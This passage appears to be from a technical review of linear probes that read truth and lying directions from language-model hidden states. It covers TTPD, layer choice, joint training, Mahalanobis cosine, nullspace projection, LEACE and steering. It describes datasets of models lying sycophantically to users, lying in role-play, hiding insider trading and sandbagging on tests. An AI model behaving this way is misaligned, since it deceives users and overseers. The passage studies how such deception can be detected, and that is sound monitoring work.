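Bürger and colleagues turned t_G into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first estimates t_G, then uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. A second logistic regression uses a statement's scores along these two directions to predict whether it is true. In effect, the classifier ranks statements along t_G and adjusts its threshold for negation.

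In a leave-one-topic-out test, TTPD reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for the mean difference. All three were trained on both affirmative and negated statements, so explicitly separating the two directions gave no advantage over logistic regression on new topics.

TTPD helped more on new types of statement. It classified comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" with 98% accuracy, compared with 90% for logistic regression, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across training samples. TTPD also did better on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on lies told in role-play.

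The number comparisons are also the best evidence that t_G is more than a sum of two separate features. They contain no "not", so a truth feature specific to affirmative statements should have separated true comparisons from false ones along both t_G and t_P, but they separated only along t_G. This fits a shared truth feature, although comparing numbers may work differently from recalling facts.

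The claim that truth takes up two dimensions has weaker support. Bürger and colleagues averaged the hidden states for true statements and for false statements in each dataset, then found the directions along which these averages varied most. The top two accounted for over 60% of the variance and closely matched t_G and t_P. Adding "and" and "or" statements or German translations produced no prominent third direction. But averaging removes most of the variation among individual hidden states, and the same two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in those.

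Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what was left. The probes could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the new direction didn't work for other topics, so it was probably a feature specific to cities. When the training data also included "and" statements, the new direction transferred to "and" and "or" statements on other topics. Some of the transferable information about truth therefore lies outside the two-dimensional subspace, and Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace is at least two-dimensional.

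Thresholds remained a problem even where the ranking was perfect. t_G separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 1.0, but TTPD still misclassified around 200 of the false ones because the threshold it had learned from other topics was in the wrong place.

A more basic limitation is that researchers can balance the data only for confounds they know about. If truth also interacts with another property q of the statement, the equation needs another term, τq t_Q. Balanced data would remove t_Q from the truth direction in the same way as t_P. But if every training statement has the same value of q, t_Q becomes part of the estimated t_G, and researchers can't detect this from the training data.

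### Which models lack a consistent direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure on negated statements comes from the language model rather than the probe. They tested base and chat versions of four Llama models. For each of the six topics, they trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated ones, and they counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

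| Language model | Topics on which transfer succeeded (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Four types of probe performed about equally well from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards: logistic regression, the mean difference, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises the margin between the classes) and a neural network. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes are enough to find it.

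The trend is plausible, but the criterion for success is very loose, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass. In the equation, success means little more than that t_G is longer than t_P. A probe could meet the criterion on all six topics and still be much worse than one trained on negated statements.

Bao and colleagues also read only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements differed most relative to their spread. This was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the 70B models. Their results therefore can't show whether a weaker model has a consistent direction in a later layer.

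Transfer to compound statements was more reliable. Bao and colleagues trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe beat chance on every topic, although "or" statements were harder than "and" statements for three of the six topics.

This result doesn't show that the probes, or the model, take the logical connective into account. Suppose a probe only counts the true parts of a statement. A true "and" statement has two true parts and a false one has one or none, so the probe ranks every true "and" statement above every false one. The same is true of "or" statements, because a true one has at least one true part and a false one has none. The two types would need different thresholds, but AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

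### From plain statements to questions

Bao and colleagues also used the same simple statements to train probes that they tested on questions, again mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU, they took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects and paired each question with one correct and one incorrect option. For TriviaQA, they sampled 20 answers per question from the model itself. The TriviaQA test is therefore a rare test of whether a direction for the truth of supplied statements carries over to the correctness of a model's own answers.

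The probes ranked the answers in both datasets better than chance and generally did better when the prompt contained a few worked examples. On MMLU, the results were almost the same when some of these examples were wrong, so the probes seem to respond to the final answer rather than to the truth of the whole text.

Bao and colleagues then used the support vector machine to filter the TriviaQA answers. It accepted 80.3% of them, and accuracy rose from 55.3% among all answers to 64.1% among the accepted ones. These figures imply that the filter kept 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The signal transfers, but it is too weak for the filter to catch most errors at that threshold. Bao and colleagues didn't compare it with filtering by the model's own answer probabilities.

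Probes trained on MMLU questions generally had lower AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on the simple statements. One possible explanation is that the model has learned whether nearly all of the simple statements are true but often hasn't learned the answer to an exam question. Its hidden states would then often contain nothing that corresponds to the "correct" label, which would make MMLU noisy training data. Armstrong and colleagues estimated their MMLU directions from even fewer examples, and those directions also performed worse than one from another dataset.

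The probes also beat chance on questions about a supporting text and on news summaries. The result on summaries is weak evidence. The correct summaries came from the original dataset and the false ones from a collection of annotated hallucinations, so a probe could tell them apart partly by style, as in the study by Liu and colleagues.

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues criticise the synthetic true/false statements in earlier work as unrealistic. They built more realistic datasets from question-answering collections and tested two open models. The results only partly confirmed the earlier findings, and generalisation to model-generated datasets remained difficult.

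### The same probe at different layers

Poulis and colleagues examined how transfer depends on the layer. They built nine tasks, six about city locations and three about arithmetic, and trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Example | Layers where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| City facts | The city of Lyon is in France. | early to middle |
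| Negated city facts | The city of Lyon is not in Peru. | early to middle |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Lyon is in France and Oslo is in Norway. | early to middle |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Lyon, Nice. | early to middle |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo. | late |
| Two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo, Delhi. | late |
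| Arithmetic, one to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late |

Probes trained on city facts were nearly perfect on new city facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated city facts, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation well.

Poulis and colleagues then estimated t_G and t_P at each layer. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for only about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G had the larger share and t_P's share was declining.

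This is close to what the equation predicts. If the two directions are roughly orthogonal, their shares of the variance are proportional to their squared lengths. At layer 7, t_P would then be about twice as long as t_G, as in the worked example. At layer 12, they would be equally long, so transfer from affirmative to negated statements should be near chance, and could fall above or below it for any particular topic. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for the base version of the same model and found transfer on four topics out of six. They may have been measuring the point at which t_G overtakes t_P, rather than a lasting inconsistency in the model.

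The early probes probably detect whether the city and the country belong together. The model may retrieve this association first and apply the "not" a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated). This can't be quite right, because the probe was trained only on affirmative statements, where polarity never varies. A probe for polarity alone would also give all negated statements similar scores, so its AUROC would be near 0.5, not 0.

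Layer choice doesn't account for every failure on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b, all close to the output, and still found reversed scores. Other differences could also matter, since their model was older and their probes were nonlinear and read the last word rather than the full stop. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer from city facts to their negations in all four of their models. One of these, Gemma-2-2b, is much smaller than the Llama-2-7B that failed in Bao and colleagues' test. The number of parameters therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a probe transfers, but these studies can't separate the effects of layer and training.

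Choosing a layer is difficult because a probe's performance on its training task doesn't show whether it will work on other tasks. At layer 7, the city probe performs excellently on its training task but poorly on a different type of statement.

### Asking the model to judge correctness

All the statement probes so far used bare sentences. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it, and read the hidden state at the final colon. For the simple city tasks, the resulting directions were almost orthogonal to those from bare sentences. Differently worded questions gave directions very similar to one another.

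An instruction to judge correctness improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Without the instruction, a probe trained on one-step sums at layer 25 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts, their negations and "and" statements, while a probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly. With it, the averages rose to 1.0 for the one-step probe and 0.96 for the two-step probe. Arithmetic and the locations of cities have little in common, so this is among the strongest transfer results for any probe trained on a single task.

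Extra words alone didn't have this effect. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with a meaningless phrase or the instruction "Read the following sentence", transfer stayed about the same as for bare sentences. Keeping the question but dropping the "Answer:" cue also left the directions close to those from bare sentences.

A possible explanation is that the probe reads the answer the model is about to give. After a question about correctness and an "Answer:" cue, the model's next word is likely to be a verdict such as "yes" or "no". The model can use the same verdicts for arithmetic and for cities, so the hidden states that lead to them may well share a direction. Such a probe could still be useful, but it should be compared with simply asking the model, which in other studies often performed about as well as a transferred probe. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's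 outputs, so the size of any advantage over asking is unknown.

The improvement also differs between model families. Instructions mainly helped probes trained on arithmetic to work on the simple city tasks in the Llama models, but mainly helped probes trained on the harder city tasks in the Gemma models. A probe trained on one prompt can also fail on the other. For city facts and their negations, performance dropped sharply at certain layers when probes trained on bare sentences were tested on statements that followed the question.

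### Counting and longer calculations

Probes transferred poorly to harder statements, with or without instructions. At layer 25, the probe for city facts still worked on negations, "and" statements and two-city counts, but it did much worse on five-city counts. Training a probe on two-city counts didn't help. It scored an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, compared with 0.82 for a task-specific probe.

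Performance declined similarly on arithmetic. A probe trained on one-step sums did considerably worse with two operations and worse still with three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because even task-specific probes can perform poorly. With the "Is the following correct?" prompt, the probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59 on its own task, which leaves almost no signal that could transfer.

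To locate the difficulty, Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the city list and trained a new probe for each length. Performance was almost perfect with two cities, dropped with three, and fell only slightly further with four or five. With two cities, "exactly 2" means "both", so the model can check two facts without counting, but with three it seems to need to count.

The 0.57 may reflect the two-city probe as much as the model. For two-city counts, a probe could succeed by measuring how many of the listed cities match the country, because more matches always make "exactly 2" more likely to be true. With five cities, the statement can be false because there are too many matches or too few, so the number of matches would be a poor guide to whether it is true. The failure therefore suggests that the two-city probe relied at least partly on a feature that coincides with truth only in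 simple cases. Five-city counts and other tasks could still share a truth feature that this probe had no reason to use. A better test of that possibility would be to train a probe on a mixture of facts, arithmetic and counting and then test it on another type of count, but nobody did this.

Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, which could confound the results, but length alone is unlikely to explain the failure on counting. The probe for city facts handled "and" statements well, even though their example of one has 21 words and their example of a five-city count has only 14. A more serious problem is that they didn't measure how often the model itself judges the counts correctly. If it often miscounts, its errors account for part of the shortfall. The largest model in their study has 9 billion parameters, and larger models or models that reason step by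 step may be much better at counting to five.

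## Joint training across kinds of truth and kinds of lying

Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on one kind of statement, so they could have missed a feature that easy and hard statements share. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared probes trained on single datasets with one probe trained on ten datasets at once. The single-dataset probes transferred well between five kinds of truth but failed on two kinds of lying. The joint probe worked on all ten datasets.

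They conclude that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, and that earlier probes failed because training on one dataset doesn't find the general ones. The evidence for partly shared directions is fairly good. But the joint probe had labelled examples from every domain in the test, so its success shows only that one direction can separate all ten datasets. It doesn't show whether anyone could have found that direction for a new kind of lying, or whether the model uses it.

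### Five kinds of truth and five kinds of lying

The first five datasets contain statements or judgments that are simply true or false.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
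| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information | "This is wrong", about the same action |

For each of the first four kinds, Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true claims, then made them false by adding "not", changing a quantity or swapping in wrong information. The ethical set has 4,000 short examples from an existing benchmark. Each claim appears as the assistant's reply to a user, and the probe's input is the average hidden state over the reply's tokens.

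A probe could transfer between the four sets by detecting negation or edited text instead of truth, because "not" occurs mainly in the false claims and the same model edited every set. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used several kinds of edit to reduce this risk. The ethical set is a useful check on negation, because either the right or the wrong judgment can contain "not". Probes also transferred to and from that set.

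The other five datasets are about lying, where the label depends on what the model seems to believe or what the situation requires.

In the sycophancy set, the model first answered multiple-choice science questions from MMLU. It then saw each question again after a biography of a supposed expert who named an answer. If the expert named a different answer and the model switched to it, the response counts as a lie. The honest control has the same question and biography, but the expert names the answer the model had already chosen. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish lies from honest responses.

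Some of these "lies" may be changes of mind. A model that defers to a physics professor on a hard physics question may have revised its answer, and if so, a truth probe shouldn't flag the response. The 70B model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been unsure. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried two filters, keeping only switches from answers the model had given a probability above 0.5, or only switches from correct answers. Both gave similar results. The filters remove the weakest cases, but the expert could still have persuaded the model in the remaining ones.

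The expectation-inverted set reuses about 600 of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, placing them after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Because the user then expects falsehoods, true statements are labeled as lies and false ones as honest.

The last three datasets come from earlier work on deception and contain the model's own responses. They cover lying in a role-play, hiding insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

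None of the ten datasets covers honest mistakes, in which the model gives a wrong answer it has good reason to believe. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about such mistakes, which are the usual case in studies of answer correctness.

### Transfer from one dataset

The main experiments used logistic regression on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is larger than the models in most of the studies so far. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues chose the layer, probe type and weight penalty to maximise transfer among the five kinds of truth, which slightly inflates those transfer scores. Within each dataset, AUROC was above 0.95.

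| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth transferred to the three deception benchmarks with mixed results. Probes built with earlier methods, including Marks and Tegmark's, also failed on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets.

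The result of 0.28 is far below chance, and reversing the probe's scores turns it into 0.72. A probe trained to label true statements as lies under the "dishonest person" instruction therefore still tends to label them as lies without it. A probe that relied partly on literal truth would behave this way, so the low score is evidence of a shared feature.

Transfer in the other direction fits this explanation less well. On the inverted set, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly under both prompts would score close to 0, and a probe for honesty in context would score close to 1, but the observed score is 0.55. The instruction may change how the model represents the statements, or the probes may mix two features that cancel out.

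### What a joint probe can and cannot establish

A probe trained on all ten datasets performed about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on only one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues take this as confirmation that domain-general truth directions exist and that the transfer failures reflect "incomplete recovery of general direction, not its absence".

They define a truth direction purely by what it can separate, so the joint probe counts as a domain-general direction whether or not the ten datasets have anything in common. For example, suppose true statements always raise the first number in the hidden state by 1, and under the "dishonest person" instruction in the expectation-inverted set, they also raise a second number by 2. Since the labels are reversed in that set, the shift from lying to honest statements is −(1, 2).

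| Prompt | Shift from lying to honest | Change in score along (1, 0) | Change along (−1, −2) | Change along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "Dishonest person" | (−1, −2) | −1 | 5 | 1 |

A mean-difference probe trained on either setting ranks the other backwards. The joint probe (1, −1) ranks both correctly. The only feature the two settings share is literal truth, which moves the joint probe's score in the wrong direction under the "dishonest person" instruction. The second feature, which appears only with that instruction, is large enough to outweigh this effect, so the joint probe succeeds without finding a deeper shared feature.

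A little linear algebra makes the point general. Let δᵢ be the mean difference between honest and lying examples in dataset i. A joint probe w has to satisfy

w·δᵢ > 0 for every i

If the ten mean differences δᵢ are linearly independent, some direction w satisfies w·δᵢ = 1 for all of them. Ten vectors in a space of 8,192 dimensions will almost always be independent, so a direction that orders the class averages correctly in every dataset is close to guaranteed, even if the mean differences are all orthogonal to one another. The experiment does show that the noise along such a direction is low enough for the probe to work on new examples, but a probe can do this without any shared feature, as the summed probe for the seven question-answering tasks illustrated.

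The successful transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared feature. A probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts without training on any empirical labels. Joint training is needed mainly for sycophancy and the inverted set, where it also provides the least evidence of a shared feature.

A more direct test would be to train on nine datasets and test on the tenth, as Liu and colleagues did on a larger scale, though not with lying. The closest result for sycophancy comes from probes trained on the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements, which scored 0.62 in the 70B chat model. Adding the deception benchmarks to the training data might raise that score. Until someone tries it, the high joint score on sycophancy shows only that a probe can work on sycophancy when its training data includes it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues recommend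 diverse training data but warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

Using one probe for everything may also limit performance. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because they chose the matching probes after seeing the results. Their synthetic experiments suggest that that gain might be reachable if the type of deception is known in advance, but a user facing an unfamiliar kind of lie wouldn't know the type.

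### A cosine weighted by the variation in the data

The plain cosine between two probes was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some with excellent transfer, such as definitional and empirical truth. Nearly orthogonal probes therefore don't have to rely on separate signals. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the low cosines to hidden states varying unevenly across dimensions. Weights on dimensions that barely vary hardly affect a probe's scores, but the plain cosine counts them as much as any others.

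Their alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Take two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their plain cosine is

(1 − 100) / (1 + 100) = −0.98

so they point in almost opposite directions. Now suppose the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.0001, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is

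(1 − 100 × 0.0001) / (1 + 100 × 0.0001) = 0.99 / 1.01 = 0.98

The probes disagree only about a number that barely changes, so they rank the examples almost identically.

The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator, w_Aᵀ Σ w_B, is the covariance between the scores w_A·h and w_B·h, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores.

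Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Azizian and colleagues used the plain cosine when they found a correlation of 0.59, so they may have understated how closely transfer depends on similarity between probes. This doesn't affect their transfer tests, in which probes failed on the left-out tasks.

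Three of the four authors later worked out why the fit is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, consider a probe whose scores on the target task are normally distributed, with equally many examples in each class. Let s be the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations within a class. The AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), as in the toy model of the seven tasks. If the target's own probe separates the classes very well, then

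cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Both quantities rise steeply near s = 0 and flatten for large s, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The last column below uses 1/√π (about 0.564), the slope they derive for the centre of the curve.

| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
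| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The formula s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the probe's scores and the true labels, coded as +1 and −1. This is expected because a target probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores that are nearly a copy of the labels. So the weighted cosine measures how well the transferred probe predicts the target's labels, and AUROC measures almost the same thing on a different scale.

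In the later experiments, the target probe was bound to separate its training examples well. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte split each target dataset in half, trained the target probe and computed the cosine on one half, and measured AUROC on the other. In the main 70B experiments, each half had at most about 2,000 examples, and a linear probe with 8,192 weights can fit almost any labels for that many examples. A close fit between cosine and AUROC therefore largely reflects agreement between two halves of the same data.

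Unsurprisingly, the relationship isn't specific to truth. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found R² values above 0.93 in three models, at several layers, and also for gender classification and general language tasks. The plain cosine gave values of only 0.06 to 0.72. The fit also weakens in the ways the theory predicts. For instance, R² falls to 0.79 if the target's direction is a mean difference rather than logistic regression weights.

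The weighted cosine is clearly the better choice for comparing probes. It can show after the fact that two probes respond to the same variation in a target dataset, but it can't predict whether a probe will work on a task without labels, because computing it requires a target probe, which needs labels to train. Someone with those labels could test the old probe directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest replacing the target probe with one found by an unsupervised method, which would remove this limitation if the method found the right direction.

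### Removing directions in stages

If general and specific directions coexist, it should be possible to isolate both. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe w, removes its direction from every hidden state, and then trains a new probe on what remains. The removal step is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step, every hidden state scores 0 along w, so the next probe has to use an orthogonal direction.

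The researchers first trained on all domains together and removed five directions. They then did the same with smaller groups of domains that still shared some signal. Finally, they trained on each domain separately to extract the directions that were left. The paper is inconsistent about how many shared directions they removed. The counts in the main text add up to 14, but the appendix gives 21 in one place and 22 in another.

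The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across all domains. After the shared directions were removed, the domain-specific directions remained accurate on their own domains but were mostly near chance on the others.

These general directions have the same limitation as the joint probe, since each came from training on every domain. Finding five of them also doesn't necessarily mean the model has five general truth features, because INLP can find several orthogonal directions even when there is only one feature. In the formality example from the start, truth shifts the hidden state along (1, 0), but logistic regression picks (1, −1) to cancel formality. Removing (1, −1) leaves the position along (1, 1), and a probe restricted to that direction still has an AUROC of 6/9, or 0.67, because part of the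 truth shift remains. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar pattern for deception, where repeatedly removing linear directions weakened the signal but didn't make it collapse.

The domain-specific results are more convincing. A single shared truth feature wouldn't produce a direction that works on new examples from one domain and fails everywhere else. Such a direction still might not represent truth, because each dataset has its own way of producing false or dishonest examples, and a trace of that process would also predict the label only in that dataset.

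### Erasing one kind of truth

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes a label's linear signal in a single step. It changes the hidden states as little as possible while making their average the same for both classes, so a linear probe can no longer use them to predict the label. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues used it to erase one kind of truth at a time, then retrained the probes on the edited states from all domains.

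Performance on the erased kind fell to chance, as the method intends. Probes for the other kinds remained nearly perfect on their own data. So different kinds of truth can't all shift the hidden states along exactly the same vector, because erasing the signal for one would then have erased it for all.

But the difference could be small. Suppose empirical truth shifts the states by (1, 0) and fictional truth by (1, 0.1), two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.995. Erasing the first coordinate removes the whole signal for empirical truth but leaves a shift of 0.1 for fictional truth. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class, true and false fictional statements remain five standard deviations apart, and a retrained probe separates them almost perfectly. A signal that survives erasure therefore doesn't show that two kinds of truth are mostly separate.

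The retrained probes transferred well to some of the remaining domains and failed completely on others, depending on which kind of truth was missing. If all the domains shared one feature and each also had its own, erasing the shared feature should have stopped transfer everywhere. The mixed results suggest that some domains share features that others lack.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also fitted a model in which every group of domains can have its own shared subspace, and estimated how much "capacity" each subspace needs to explain the transfer scores. The subspaces with the largest capacities were shared by three to six domains. The researchers describe this as mathematical validation of their hypothesis, but the model assumes that AUROC above chance is a sum of contributions from shared subspaces, which is a rough approximation at best. Because these contributions can't be negative,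 the model can't represent the reversed scores from the expectation-inverted set. The fit shows that several directions, each shared by some of the domains, can describe the results, but other structures might describe them as well.

### Base and chat models

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared how well probes for the four factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying before and after post-training.

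| Model | AUROC on sycophancy, base model | AUROC on sycophancy, chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama-8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A 3B Llama model showed the same drop. Two Qwen models showed it only with a much stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so the effect partly depends on how the probe is trained. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods in activation space, and that this may help explain why chat models flatter users more. The drop in transfer is fairly consistent, but the explanation is speculative because post-training changes many things at once, and it isn't obvious why representing sycophancy more separately would make a model more sycophantic.

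*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports much better transfer between sycophancy and factual falsehoods. Pandey trained logistic regression probes on prompts in which a user proposes a right or wrong trivia answer and asks whether it is correct, then tested them on true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

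These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies label different things. Pandey labels whether the user's claim is wrong, and his probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. This essentially tests statement truth in two formats. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues label whether the model's own response departs from its earlier answer, and they read the tokens of that response. A model could represent the user's claim as wrong while reading it, but no longer represent this in the same way once it starts to agree.

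Pandey's alternative explanation is that mean-difference directions capture the signal common to both tasks, while probes trained on the full hidden state overfit to features of one task. But his appendix describes the probes that scored 0.83 to 0.85 as logistic regressions on the full hidden state, the same general type that failed for Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues. The type of probe is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

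His training experiment is more relevant to the claim about post-training. He used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to discourage agreement with mistaken users. In Mistral-7B, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2%, while transfer from sycophancy to factual statements barely changed (0.844 to 0.836). In Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 52% to 28% and transfer fell from 0.674 to 0.648. So a model can become much less sycophantic without representing users' wrong claims more like other falsehoods. The experiment used only 1,000 training pairs and changed only some attention weights, so full post-training may well have other effects.

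A comparison of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which have the same base weights but different post-training, supports the same conclusion. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the first model to 3.5% in the second, while the share of top-ranked attention heads that mattered for both sycophancy and factual falsehoods fell only from 79% to 71%. However, two behaviors can share heads without sharing a direction. Pandey found that agreement with opinions, where no answer is factually right, involves some of the same heads but a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual correctness.

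### Steering with general and specific directions

To test whether these directions influence what the model says, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues steered Llama-8B by adding a direction to its internal activity while it processed a question. They used one general and 14 domain-specific directions from a staged removal on their own datasets and several earlier ones. They steered at layer 15 and chose the sign to push the model away from lying.

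The test set was 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. Each question came with the correct answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name. The outcome was the change in

log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes typically correspond to a rise of about 5% and a fall of about 7% in the ratio P(a⁺)/P(a⁻). The effects were largest, roughly +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore mostly adjusted confidence and seldom corrected mistakes. The helpful domain-specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

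Effects this small need to be compared with those of random directions of the same length, since any disturbance to a layer will change the answer probabilities a little. The choice of questions also favours the specific directions, because SimpleQA tests factual recall and most of those directions came from datasets of facts. The general direction also had to separate sycophantic from honest responses, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A general direction trained without sycophancy might have done better.

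A weak steering effect is also not unusual for a good classifier, as Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression probe for LLaMA-2-13B showed earlier. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise describes cases where success at detecting deception does not match success at controlling it.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones may influence what the model says. If so, much of the argument against a single truth feature is correct, and general directions would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. A joint probe for ten domains would then combine signals that each work in some of them, and its value for an eleventh would depend on whether one of those signals also works there. Steering with a general direction on logical, ethical and fictional questions as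 well as factual ones would help test this account, since steering with a truth feature that the model uses everywhere should improve its answers to all of them.

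## Projecting out the question and selecting transferable components

Joint training gives a probe a wider range of tasks to learn from. Another approach is to first remove the part of the hidden state that reflects the task. This might help the probe transfer better, because hidden states usually differ more between tasks than between correct and incorrect answers.

The best result of this kind comes from subtracting the question's direction from the answer's hidden state. A probe trained this way on general questions worked almost as well on biology questions as the same design trained on biology. But a probe given only the questions came fairly close, and comparing ten sampled answers, which needs no training, did better. These methods also provide little evidence about whether tasks share a truth direction, because they discard variation instead of matching one task's direction to another's.

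### When discarding variation helps

A constant offset between tasks, like the gaps between the clusters in Azizian and colleagues' plots, doesn't change a linear probe's AUROC. AUROC falls when the probe gives weight to a feature that varies within the new task for reasons unrelated to correctness.

Suppose a probe's score is the sum of two numbers in the hidden state. In every task, the first averages 3 units higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second reflects the topic of the question. It correlated with correctness in the training data, but in the new task it varies independently, with a standard deviation of 3. The score then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 within each group, and its AUROC on the new task is Φ(3/(3.16·√2)) = 0.75. Without the second number, the AUROC would be 0.98.

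Dropping the second number would hurt if it carried information about correctness in the new task. This can't be checked without labels for that task, so every method relies on an assumption about which directions to drop. Domain-adversarial training assumes they are the directions that reveal which dataset an example came from. The methods below rely on other assumptions.

### Subtracting the question from the answer

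Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, propose removing whatever the answer's hidden state has in common with the question's. They call this Question-Answer Orthogonal Decomposition (QAOD). Let h_Q be the hidden state at the question's last token and h_A the one at the answer's last token, both from the same layer. The part of h_A that remains is

v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

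which is orthogonal to h_Q. Here is how it works with two-number hidden states:

| Question state h_Q | Answer state h_A | Projection onto the question | Remainder v |
|---|---|---|---|
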